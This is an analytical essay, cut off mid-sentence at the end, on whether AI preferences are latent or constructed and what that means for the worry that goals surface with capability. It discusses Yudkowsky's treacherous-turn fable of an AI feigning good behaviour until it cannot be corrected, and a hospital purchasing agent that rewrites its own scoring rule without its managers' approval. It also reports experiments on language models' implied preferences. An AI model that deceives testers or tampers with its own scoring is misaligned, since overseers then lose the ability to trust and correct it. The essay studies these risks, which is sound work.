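# Constructed preferences in AI systems: do they weaken or strengthen the worry that goals surface with capability?

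## The worry that an AI's goals show only once it can act on them

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Developers mostly check for this by running a system in limited settings, watching what it does and correcting what they dislike. A common worry in the field is that these checks are less informative than they appear. A system with few options may behave well because good behaviour is the best way to get what it is after, or because bad behaviour would be corrected. With more skill, tools or freedom, the same system may act on goals that nobody had seen. This appearance of unwelcome goals once a system can do more can be called "surfacing".

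The worry usually assumes that an AI already has a settled ranking of options it has never had, called a latent preference. A constructed preference, by contrast, is a ranking that forms only as the system meets, considers or answers questions about the options. If AI systems construct their preferences, there may be no hidden goal to surface. But then there may also be nothing for a test to detect, and the system's first choice among the options could depend on wording or circumstance. Whether this weakens or strengthens the worry depends on exactly how the worry works.

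### The smile-maker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the worry out step by step in *Context disaster*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. He starts with a fable that he admits is extremely oversimplified. Programmers who want an AI to make people happy train it to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by performing its assigned tasks well. Later it controls some simple robots and discovers that tickling people also works, so the programmers patch that. As it grows smarter, it reads Wikipedia and learns about heroin, which would produce enormous amounts of happiness as its goal defines the word. Remembering the patch, it predicts that the programmers would edit its goal again if it tried to use heroin, so it behaves as reassuringly as it can and waits. Eventually it converts every galaxy it can reach into tiny molecular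 computers that implement whatever meets its definition of happiness with the fewest resources.

The AI kept deciding in the same way, without malfunctioning, as the list of things it could do grew. Yudkowsky uses "context disaster" for a case where good results from a weak AI fail to carry over to a stronger one.

He is careful about how much he infers from change alone. Drawing balls from a barrel supports statistical guarantees only about later draws from that same barrel. But in a trivial sense the future is always a different barrel, and nobody therefore doubts that electrons will weigh the same next year. So he accepts that he needs specific reasons to expect the strong AI to differ from the weak one in a way that matters, and he gives three.

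He labels one "more options, more problems". Call the AI's utility function $U$: a rule that gives every outcome a score, which the AI tries to make as high as it can. Call our own values $V$, scaled so that 0 is the worth of never running the AI at all. At an early time $t$ the AI can think of and carry out policies from a narrow set $\Pi_1$. At a later time $u$ it has a wider set $\Pi_2$. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy in $\Pi_1$ that the AI expects to score highest by $U$, and $\pi_2$ the one it expects to score highest in $\Pi_2$. Since the programmers and the AI may expect different things, each gets its own expectation $\mathbb{E}$. The trouble then looks like this:

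$$\mathbb{E}^{\text{prog}}_t[V \mid \pi_1] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}^{\text{AI}}_t[V \mid \pi_1] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}^{\text{AI}}_u[V \mid \pi_2] < 0$$

Early on, the programmers expect the AI's favourite policy to be good by human values, and the AI predicts the same. Later, the AI's favourite policy is bad by human values, and the AI can predict this.

Suppose good work earns 100 smiles and is worth +5 to us, while sloppy work earns 20 smiles and is worth −1. If these are the only options, the smile-counter and a person of good will both choose good work. Now suppose heroin becomes an option, earning 10,000 smiles and worth −1,000. The scores of the old options haven't changed, but the smile-counter now chooses heroin, which is the best option by $U$ and the worst by $V$.

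Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect such a gap to widen as the AI's options increase. If $U$ is an imperfect copy of $V$, then picking the option with the highest $U$ also favors options that $U$ overrates, and a longer list contains more of them. He calls this Goodhart's Curse. Patches help less than one would hope, because forbidding tickling doesn't remove whatever made it attractive, and the most similar option still allowed will score almost as high on $U$.

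The treacherous turn differs from this by one sign. The middle term becomes negative:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\text{AI}}_t[V \mid \pi_1] < 0$$

The programmers still expect a good result, but the AI already knows that its present course leads to an outcome they would hate. Yudkowsky adds that the AI expects the outcome before time $u$ to look good to us. Only the long run is bad, so the early record shows no problems.

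He calls the remaining class "revving into the red". In these cases, heavy optimisation pushes some part of the system in a strange direction, even though the AI has no new options in the world and isn't deceiving anyone. One of his examples is an AI that weighs theories of the universe by their simplicity. During development it considers only ordinary theories and acts sanely. With more computing power, it starts to consider theories in which the universe is unimaginably large, and tiny probabilities of vast effects come to dominate its decisions.

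Only a treacherous turn involves concealment. If an AI will cause trouble simply because its options widen, it could truthfully say at time $t$ that it has no plans to give anyone heroin, having never considered it. A treacherous turn requires the AI to have a goal that reaches past the end of testing, a model of what the programmers hope to see, and the expectation that they would change the goal if they saw it. In the fable, the AI needs all of these to postpone giving people heroin, but none of them to tickle people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the phrase "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), also applied it to an AI that simply stumbles on a terrible way of reaching its goal. Yudkowsky's narrower use is more helpful here because the two cases call for different evidence.

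### What a clean test record is worth

The obvious answer to this worry is to test more carefully. John Danaher, a legal scholar who reviewed Bostrom's book chapter by chapter on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), called this the safety test objection. It holds that if engineers rigorously test an AI in a constrained environment before releasing it, the testing should ensure that it poses no existential risk, meaning no risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. Bostrom replies that behaving nicely during such tests serves friendly and unfriendly AIs equally well, so engineers cannot use it to tell them apart.

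Danaher found the reply conceivable, but it seemed to him to imply that no amount of evidence could ever rule out a future betrayal, and even that a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding. He developed this objection in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). Sceptical theists are believers who answer the problem of evil by denying that humans can tell whether apparently pointless suffering really is pointless. Danaher argues that Bostrom reasons the same way when he denies that engineers can infer real benevolence from an AI's apparent benevolence. Danaher sees two possible conclusions. Perhaps the treacherous turn is a kind of absurdity, since it casts doubt on inferences that engineers routinely and successfully make about their machines, and Bostrom should give it up or revise it. Or perhaps Bostrom is right, in which case he is not worried enough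 and all AI research should stop.

Yudkowsky's answer in the Arbital entry uses likelihood ratios. Suppose someone is due to hand you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday can't reassure you, because both an altruist and a con man would hand them over. By Bayes' rule, evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. Here the likelihood ratio is about 1:1, so if you began with a one in ten suspicion that he was a con man, you would still have it after a hundred bills.

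He denies that this amounts to general scepticism, since it is much easier to see why a con artist would cultivate a warm handshake than why a benevolent being would create malaria. Other evidence also remains available. If developers monitored and permanently logged an AI's thinking, they might catch its first intention to hide something.

The reply holds for a deceptive AI that never slips, but it weakens quickly for one that sometimes does. If a scheming AI gave itself away in just 1% of tests, and the slips were independent, then 300 clean tests would cut a one in ten suspicion to about one in 180. The reply's force therefore depends on how good the AI is at pretending, and it doesn't establish how large the suspicion should have been before testing. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn*, argued in 2016 that it should be small, because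 lies are hard to keep consistent and a system with limited resources will therefore find it much easier to learn human values than to learn to fake them.

Goertzel's point doesn't apply to a smile-counter that makes no attempt to deceive, though, and Yudkowsky's arithmetic doesn't depend on deception either. Where good work is the only source of smiles, an AI that counts smiles and an AI that cares about people will both work well, so their records would not distinguish them. A test with more options would, because the smile-counter will choose tickling if it is available. For the danger that comes with wider options, then, Danaher's objection survives in a modified form, since an AI can be tested on the options that matter before they become dangerous. A competent deceiver would pass such a test, but a system with nothing to hide would not know to change its behavior.

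### The choice that nobody can rehearse

Some options, however, are too dangerous to offer an AI as a test. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and regards it as the most fundamental one in controlling what an AI is motivated to do. Developers can train and test an AI only on safe inputs, where even a bad choice does limited harm, but they need to know how it will act on dangerous inputs, where it could go rogue and succeed. Testing it on a dangerous input would create the risk they want to rule out, and if the AI did take over, they could not correct the mistake and try again.

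Carlsmith does not think that being unable to test an AI safely in dangerous situations makes the problem hopeless by itself. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him if given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. The AI also doesn't have to behave well in every imaginable dangerous situation, only in those it will actually meet. But other problems make it hard to generalize from safe inputs to dangerous ones. Developers may be unable to judge whether behaviour on safe inputs is good, or unable to produce good behaviour even when they can judge it. They cannot get some inputs at all, such as a world in which someone has really cured cancer. The AI may be working against them, and they mostly cannot see how it reaches its decisions. As AIs grow more capable, fewer inputs are safe, because a system that can manipulate people well enough is dangerous in any long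 conversation.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try", an older name for this idea, because nobody learns from a failure that kills everyone. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith ties the phrase to the first moment when AIs hold a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to disempower all humans if they try. He distinguishes between a single AI that could do this alone, a group that could do it by coordinating, and many AIs that seize power separately, over a short or long period. Carlsmith thinks the world could and should avoid ever giving one system that advantage. He worries more about groups, since people will probably use some AIs to hold others in check.

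He also argues that a "first critical try" is not unusual in itself. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try on the assumption that it holds no poison. Engineers landed people on the moon by first learning enough from lower-stakes work. He takes the real claim to be that with AI, one cannot learn enough from lower-stakes cases that resemble the decisive one. That claim needs its own support, and he thinks a particularly important part of that support is that an AI might actively work against efforts to learn about it.

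### Whether good motives travel further than skills

Yudkowsky holds that capabilities generalise further than alignment, because the world corrects a false belief or a failed plan, while nothing comparable corrects a goal that merely looked right on the cases at hand. Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues the reverse, on the grounds that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want in new situations long before they can get it. In language model training, the reward model, which scores outputs, is often just a small layer on top of the main network, and it works well without much effort. An AI that is unsure about a strange option can also assume that the option is bad.

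In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of this dispute, Steven Byrnes (2025) illustrates the optimists' view by noting that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is already against it. His counterexample is humans, who invented ice cream, video games and birth control, and so changed their options until drives that once served reproduction rather well now often do not. An AI that keeps discovering new ideas would change its own options in the same way. Byrnes thinks the disagreement is about whether the AI's motive to be helpful or obedient is robust enough to survive this change, and he is mostly pessimistic.

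Millidge's evidence seems strongest on a point the pessimists can grant, that an AI can judge new options by human standards. The AI in Yudkowsky's fable knows its programmers would hate the heroin, but it acts on its own standard instead. Millidge also allows that a system optimising directly against a reward model may find the places where the model is wrong, which is Goodhart's Curse again. His argument does give a reason to think that if an AI really had a good standard and acted on it, that standard would extend to options the AI had never encountered.

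Both camps thus assume that such a standard exists. In Yudkowsky's formulas, the AI's beliefs and options change between $t$ and $u$, but $U$ stays the same. He explicitly supposes that the AI behaves coherently enough for us to view it as having one consistent utility function. Heroin has a score before the AI has heard of it, just as Byrnes's verdict on the super-plague exists before anyone offers him one. Pessimists and optimists disagree about whether we will like the AI's verdict, but both assume that it is already settled in the AI before an occasion reveals it.

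## What it means for a preference to be constructed

Economists have traditionally made the same assumption about people. In the standard theory of choice, a person ranks every option she might face and takes the highest one available, so her choices reveal a ranking she already had. From the late 1960s onwards, experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic made that assumption hard to believe, at least for some kinds of choice.

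### Gamblers who disagreed with themselves

Their early studies used simple gambles. When people chose between two gambles, they attended mostly to the chances of winning and losing, but when they put a price on a gamble, they attended mostly to the sums of money. Lichtenstein and Slovic reasoned that they could therefore design pairs in which someone would choose one gamble and set a higher price on the other. They tried this in several studies, including one on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes a typical pair from the casino, where each chip was worth 25 cents:

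- a safer bet, with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- a long shot, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

On average, the two bets pay the same:

$$\tfrac{11}{12}(12) - \tfrac{1}{12}(24) \;=\; 9 \;=\; \tfrac{2}{12}(79) - \tfrac{10}{12}(5)$$

Each gambler first chose one of the bets and later named the lowest price at which she would sell each. People chose the two bets about equally often, but they set the higher price on the long shot roughly 88% of the time. Those who had chosen the safer bet still priced the long shot higher 87% of the time, so a gambler's choice barely helped predict which bet she would price higher.

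Psychologists call this a preference reversal. It violates procedure invariance, the principle that a person's preference should not depend on how an experimenter elicits it. Lichtenstein and Slovic also showed that people who stuck to such answers, as some did, could keep losing money indefinitely. Suppose a woman prefers the safer bet but values it at 7 chips and the long shot at 10. If she sticks to these answers, an experimenter can sell her the long shot for 10 chips, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 7. She has then lost 3 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the process.

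In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals as applied to economics. They worked from a list of thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that people might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They added special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

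A reversal could mean that people's preferences run in a circle, or that choosing and pricing don't measure the same thing. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations in 1990 by adding a sum of money that lay between a person's two prices. Someone who prices the long shot at 10 chips but chooses 8 chips over it has overpriced it. Only 10% of the reversals were circular, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance, mostly because people overpriced the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that people who must answer in dollars give more weight to amounts already in dollars. When he and two colleagues replaced money with prizes such as dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

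The gap between methods can be much larger. In another study, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over a rival that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences in the course of answering, instead of reading them off a "master list". He quotes an old exchange between baseball umpires, which Tversky and Richard Thaler had applied to preferences. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic applies this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and environmental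 policies. Someone can construct her view of a new surgical treatment and still already know that she likes coffee. An AI's first chance to use a significant new power would plausibly be more like the choice about surgery, because it would be important and unfamiliar.

### Discovering a preference instead of making one

Plott kept the idea of settled preferences. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, he had granted that direct tests can refute the theory of rational choice, and that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences but do not always know them. Many kinds of biases can sway them in an unfamiliar task, but with enough practice and incentive, their choices come to reflect a stable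 underlying ranking.

The discovered preference hypothesis is hard to test because an economist can always blame an odd result on too little practice. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001) note in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory* that the hypothesis therefore appears to protect the standard theory from contrary evidence, and they consider how an experimenter could control for the confusions it predicts. Sugden (2024) recalls their results in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* and reports that violations of the standard theory often persisted even when people had repeated, paid experience of a task, sometimes in markets. Ferreira and Gravel call the evidence mixed in *Revealing preference discovery*, since in several other experiments people's choices moved towards the rational benchmark with experience.

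Even when choices do converge, practice may have either uncovered a preference or created one. Someone who loses money whenever she contradicts herself has a reason to become consistent, whether or not she had a preference all along. If practice uncovers preferences, people with the same tastes who practise in different ways should end up with the same ranking. If practice creates them, those people might end up with different rankings, each of them consistent.

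Kahneman objected to Plott's method on other grounds. As Sugden recounts, he thought Plott took rational choices for granted and used psychology only to explain mistakes. He compared this to a theory of vision that explained only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog, which is evidence that they use blur to judge distance in general, so blur also helps explain why they are usually right. A developer who studied only an AI's bad choices would make a similar error, because its good choices also come from some process, and that process may not produce good choices in other situations.

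The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson defends settled preferences differently. He accepts that tasks and descriptions influence choices, but thinks researchers have drawn sweeping conclusions from unusual tasks. People find it hard to judge how good something is in absolute terms, so they rely on whatever comparison is in front of them, and experimenters then observe its influence. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, lists his further claims that "inherent" preferences are common and important, and that researchers should ask where such dormant preferences come from. Simonson thinks people can have these preferences about things that do not exist yet. Some people were presumably disposed to like a phone with a map before anyone had built one. He expects inherent preferences to matter most when people actually experience a thing and have fewer comparisons to distract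 them.

If Simonson is right, a person can already have a preference for an option that nobody has invented, and the worry about AI relies on this possibility. *Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to Simonson, objects that his notion of an inherent preference is unclear and that stable preferences are compatible with construction. The second point seems right to me, because a person could work out her preference on the spot and reach the same answer every time.

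### One word for three models

The word "constructed" thus covers at least two different situations, and both differ from already having the preference stored. To see the difference between them, suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. Managers score the agent's work with a rule that counts only how cheaply it buys, so buying sturdy surgical gloves lowers its score and buying flimsy ones that tear raises it. An administrator then updates the purchasing software and, for the first time, gives the agent permission to edit the file that contains the rule. The agent could leave the rule alone, or it could rewrite the rule without asking anyone so that sturdy gloves no longer lower its score. Rewriting the rule would get better gloves to the wards and raise the agent's score, but it would also take a decision away from the managers.

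If the agent has a stored ranking, it already prefers setting its own scoring rule to working to someone else's, much as an employee may know for years that she would rather be her own boss. Gaining permission to edit the file changes what the agent can do but not its ranking.

Alternatively, the agent might have a fixed evaluation rule, a stable way of scoring options that gives the same verdict on a new option whatever the wording or circumstances. Such an agent may hold no view about editing the file until it gets the chance, when it works out, say, which action will earn the most points, and edits the file. The preference is new, but the rule already determined it, much as the rules of multiplication determine a calculator's answer even when nobody has multiplied those two numbers before. A different fixed rule, such as doing only what the managers would approve of, would just as reliably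 lead the agent to leave the file alone.

The third possibility is context-dependent construction, in which the agent's verdict depends on features of the situation that do not change the option itself. The agent might rewrite the rule if a manager has just asked it to fix faults in the purchasing system, and leave the rule alone if she has asked it to check who can change the hospital's controls. The file, the permission and the consequences for the wards are the same in both cases.

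For the worry about surfacing, the important distinction is between a fixed evaluation rule and context-dependent construction. Yudkowsky's smile-counter constructs its view of heroin only when it reads about the drug, but anyone who knew its rule could have predicted that view. Showing that an AI had never considered an option therefore does little to show that it had no latent preference about it. One would have to show that the AI could have judged the option differently on another occasion.

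A single agent may also fit different models of preference for different options. The hospital's agent could rank suppliers by a fixed rule it has applied thousands of times and still have no settled preference about its own scoring file.

### How a fixed weighing can produce opposite choices

Context-dependent construction need not be random. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from*, give a formal model in which an agent's choices change with the context although something underneath them stays fixed. Let $X$ be the set of alternatives. Each alternative has various properties, but at any moment the agent forms its preferences from only some of these, which Dietrich and List call the motivationally salient ones. The set of properties that currently count is the agent's motivational state, $M$. The agent also has a weighing relation, $\geq$, which ranks combinations of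 properties against each other. It then weakly prefers $x$ to $y$ in state $M$ under the following condition:

$$x \succsim_M y \iff \{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \;\geq\; \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\}$$

In words, the agent lists the properties of each alternative, crosses out those that do not currently count, and compares what remains.

Their example concerns cakes, which may be sweet ($S$) or healthy ($H$). The agent's weighing is $\{S,H\} > \{H\} > \{S\} > \varnothing$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty set. When both properties count, the agent prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet cake that isn't healthy. When only sweetness counts, it prefers the sweet one, because the healthy cake has no property that counts. The preference reverses because health has dropped out of the comparison, while the agent's weighing of health against sweetness stays the same.

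The hospital agent can behave in the same way. Let $B$ be the property of getting better supplies to the wards, and $K$ the property of keeping the managers in charge of the scoring rule. Rewriting the rule has $B$, and leaving it alone has $K$. Suppose the agent always weighs them like this:

$$\{B,K\} > \{K\} > \{B\} > \varnothing$$

| The manager asks the agent to | Properties that count | Rewriting has | Leaving has | The agent prefers |
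|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear up faults that send poor gloves to the wards | $\{B\}$ | $\{B\}$ | $\varnothing$ | rewriting |
| check who can alter the hospital's controls | $\{K\}$ | $\varnothing$ | $\{K\}$ | leaving |
| do both at once | $\{B,K\}$ | $\{B\}$ | $\{K\}$ | leaving |

This agent always ranks its managers' control above better gloves, yet it overrides the managers whenever a task directs its attention to the gloves alone. A tester could easily miss this. If she asks whether it would bypass its managers to get better gloves, she has mentioned both properties, so the agent weighs both and truthfully answers that it would not. It may still rewrite the rule the following week, when a routine request mentions only the gloves.

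Dietrich and List derive the model from two axioms, which limit the behaviour it can accommodate. The first is that an agent is indifferent between alternatives that have the same properties among those that count. The second is that when new properties start to count, the agent's preference between two alternatives that both lack them doesn't change. An agent satisfies both axioms exactly when a single weighing relation can represent its preferences, provided that the properties common to any two possible motivational states also form a possible state. The second axiom allows the hospital agent to change its choice when $K$ starts to count, because leaving the rule alone has $K$. It doesn't allow the agent to switch because the manager has mentioned cheaper electricity if neither option would provide it.

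Predicting actual choices also requires a motivation function, which is a hypothesis about which properties count in which contexts. If that function is constant, the same properties count in every context, so the agent's preferences never change with context and the model reduces to a variant of the standard one. A fixed evaluation rule is then a special case in which neither the properties that count nor the way they are weighed changes.

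An economist might reply that the agent's preferences never change, and that the manager's request only gives it information. A request to clear up faults might suggest, for example, that she has authorised changes to the file. This explanation will sometimes be right, but Dietrich and List doubt that it works in general. New information rules possibilities out, so an agent that only learns cannot easily keep switching back and forth as its surroundings change. They also describe a man fighting alcoholism who stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, the appeal of wine would become salient and reverse his present preference. He already knows what wine is like, so it is hard to see what he would learn there.

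Dietrich and List see more promise in another way of keeping preferences stable. On this view, the agent perceives the same alternatives differently in each context, but its preferences among alternatives as it perceives them never change. The hospital agent would then be choosing between a repair and no repair in one case, and between tampering and honesty in the other. Both descriptions predict the same choices, and they think psychological evidence may be needed to decide between them. Under either description, the problem is what the agent notices, so a developer would not fix it by teaching the agent to weigh the managers' control even more heavily.

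Dietrich and List's basic model is simpler than what happened in the casino. In the model, a property either counts or does not, and the weighing stays fixed. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers seem to have used both chances and payoffs whether they were choosing or pricing, but weighted them differently in the two tasks. An AI's weighing could also vary, which would make its choices harder to predict than the table suggests.

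### Three ways to meet an option for the first time

An agent can "meet" an option in more than one sense. It may only represent the option, meaning it has some idea of what the option is. It may reason about the option and compare it with others. Or it may actually have the option, so that choosing it would make something happen.

People can have preferences about options they don't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, which does not require a choice, and *Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008) gives the example of what someone would prefer to do if he became emperor of Rome. But such preferences can be wrong guesses. *Preference Discovery*, a paper by economists who model how people learn their own tastes, mentions that one of its authors believed she would not enjoy celeriac until she first tried it and liked it.

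A language model, an AI system that learns from a vast amount of text, will have represented many options it has never had. When the hospital gives such a system access to the scoring file, only the permission is new, because the system has already processed stories about salesmen who falsified their own figures, pupils who changed their grades, and fictional machines that tampered with their own rewards. If its developers asked during testing whether it would rewrite a scoring rule, it has also reasoned about that option.

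This makes it more plausible that a language model already has settled preferences about its new powers when it gets them. But its training text would also have included stories in which a nurse breaks a foolish rule and saves a patient. A model that has learned from both kinds of story might already have a firm view about which kind applies to its own case, or it might form a view only when the situation arises, and that view could go either way. Knowing that the model has read about an option isn't enough to tell us which of these is true.

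A person can hear about an option for the first time only once, but developers can repeat a language model's first encounter with an option as often as they like if the model has no memory of earlier conversations. This is possible because the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets and that determine how it responds, normally stay the same between conversations unless developers train it further.

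### How to tell the models apart

This makes it possible to run some tests on an AI that are awkward or impossible to run properly on a person. The simplest is to change the wording and keep the facts the same. A tester could ask the hospital agent to clear up faults in one run and to check the controls in another. The tester could also ask it to choose between rewriting the rule and leaving it alone, then in a separate run ask it to rate each option out of 100, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with choices and prices. An agent with a stored ranking or a fixed evaluation rule should give the same verdict each time. To rule out the economist's reply about information, the tester should state in every version whether the managers have authorised changes. If the verdict still changes, the wording is affecting it in some way other than by supplying facts.

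The test can't distinguish a stored ranking from a fixed evaluation rule, since both would pass. It also doesn't measure whether the verdict is good, and an agent concealing its goals may pass it easily.

Changing the order of the questions is more revealing, because it can show whether the agent treats one answer as more authoritative than another. Kahneman described an informal study of this kind in correspondence with Sugden. He and Tversky had asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already bought, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People who answered the lost-ticket question first often refused to buy another, but changed their answer to "buy" when they reached the cash question. People who answered the cash question first said they would buy and stuck to it. The order affected the first answer, but people tended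 to end up choosing to buy either way, which is roughly what one would expect if they had a settled preference that the lost-ticket question obscured.

But in other cases, people were dumbfounded to see that they had given conflicting answers about a health policy, depending on whether the question counted lives saved or lives lost, and neither answer struck them as the true one. Kahneman concluded that in such cases the preference is gone. These were informal observations about people, but the same distinction applies to the hospital agent. A tester could let it correct a typing error in the scoring file, then adjust a threshold, then offer it the chance to rewrite the rule, and compare this with offering the rewrite straight away. If the agent reaches the same verdict by both routes once it has considered everything, the order was only a distraction. If it reaches a different verdict by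 each route and defends both, its preference is path-dependent.

Neither result means much unless researchers repeat each test from a fresh start, with identical wording and order and no memory of earlier runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent's answers may differ between runs for reasons unrelated to the wording. Suppose it rewrites the rule in 14 of 20 runs under one wording and in 9 of 20 under the other. The gap of 25 percentage points is only about 1.7 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation in such a gap, so luck could easily explain it. With the same rates over 200 runs per wording, the gap would be more than five times its standard error.

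Fresh starts also guard against misleading consistency. An agent that decides early in a conversation to leave the rule alone may repeat and defend that decision whenever the tester raises it again, because it is now responding partly to its own earlier answer. Ten identical answers are therefore much better evidence that something was settled beforehand when they come from ten fresh starts than when they come from one conversation, where they may all reflect a single construction.

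## What experiments show about language models' preferences

Researchers have run several of these tests on language models, usually by making a model choose between two options thousands of times, each time in a new conversation. Some have found a single ranking that becomes clearer as models grow more capable. Others have found that the ranking changes with the task surrounding the question, or that no single ranking can explain the choices.

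### One ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the descriptions. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in value and that they had compared least.

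A model may choose the kayak over a coffee mug in eight runs out of ten, so it has no strict ranking that a researcher could simply write down. Random utility models are a standard way of handling this. They give every option a score that varies a little from one occasion to the next, and they assume that the chooser takes whichever option scores higher at the time. Mazeika and colleagues use a version that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s. The score of each outcome follows a bell curve with a mean $m$, its typical value, and a variance $v$, which measures how much it fluctuates. If the scores fluctuate independently, the choice between $x$ and $y$ depends on the gap between their means, compared with how much the two scores fluctuate together:

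$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The model should choose $x$ with a probability equal to the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1, the mug has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of ½. The denominator is then 1, and the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. If both variances were 2, the same gap between the means would give only 69%.

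Mazeika and colleagues used some of the choices to estimate a mean and a variance for every outcome, then checked how well these numbers predicted the remaining choices. The predictions were more accurate for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used as a rough measure of capability. More capable models also answered more decisively, with a correlation of 0.80, and came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible prizes, weighted by their probabilities. They contradicted themselves less, too. Random choices would produce a cycle, such as preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' choices did so in under 1%.

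The ranking also seems to correspond to something inside the models. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple statistical probes to predict an outcome's score from a model's internal activity as it processed text describing it. The probes did little better than guessing with the smallest models, but with the largest they did nearly as well as scores fitted directly to the models' choices. The researchers then asked open questions, such as which one painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

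No developer would have wanted some of these preferences. OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices implying that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues say it may deny favouring any country's people if asked outright. Larger models were less willing to accept futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. More reassuringly, they also tended to give lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. A ranking that thousands of choices reveal but direct questions miss is close to what people fear when they worry that goals surface with capability.

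These results therefore favour either a stored ranking or a fixed evaluation rule, and the design can't distinguish between them. The strongest support for these explanations comes from robustness checks on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The scores hardly changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, relabelled the options, or placed the question within long records of software repairs.

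Some models picked "A" whichever outcome came first, which initially looked like a preference for the letter alone. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car. But it consistently took the money when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it isn't allowed to state it directly. Treating such answers as a 50–50 split also made the fitted scores better at predicting other choices. The explanation is convincing for the car, because a settled ranking with a near tie around $3,000 would produce that pattern.

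However, all these checks change features that have little to do with the choice. A record of software repairs gives a model no reason to care more about cars or less about money. If the same properties counted in every check, in Dietrich and List's sense, Mazeika and colleagues could have found a well-behaved ranking even in a model that would rank things differently during a different task.

### The same choice in five tasks

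In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two options to complete a writing task. The task was a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth, neutral setting, the models saw only the question. They could reason for up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, before answering. The two experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices from five models.

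In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has better "vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether each pair of task settings produced different choices. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. The figure was also 37% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B alone, which they then tested by changing only the wording of the question or the randomness of its answers. Rewording produced a significant difference in 10% of comparisons and randomness in 5%, which is about what chance would produce at the usual threshold. The task setting therefore affected this model's choices more than rewording did.

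All five models also shifted in the same direction, ranking countries in the Global South higher, relative to their own average, when writing a video script, and countries in the Global North higher in the neutral setting. An auditor who tested only the neutral setting would have overestimated the models' bias towards rich countries in most of the other tasks.

The other experiment was more like Mazeika and colleagues' experiment. It used 50 outcomes concerning human lives, money, animals, world events, power for AI systems, and the model's own survival and values. Each model compared every pair in every setting, and the researchers fitted separate Thurstonian scores for each setting, with "no change" fixed at zero. The overall order barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two settings, where 1 would mean identical orders. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly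 between at least one pair of settings.

These figures are compatible because a rank correlation over 50 outcomes is forgiving. If $d$ is the number of places an outcome moves and $n$ is the number of outcomes, then

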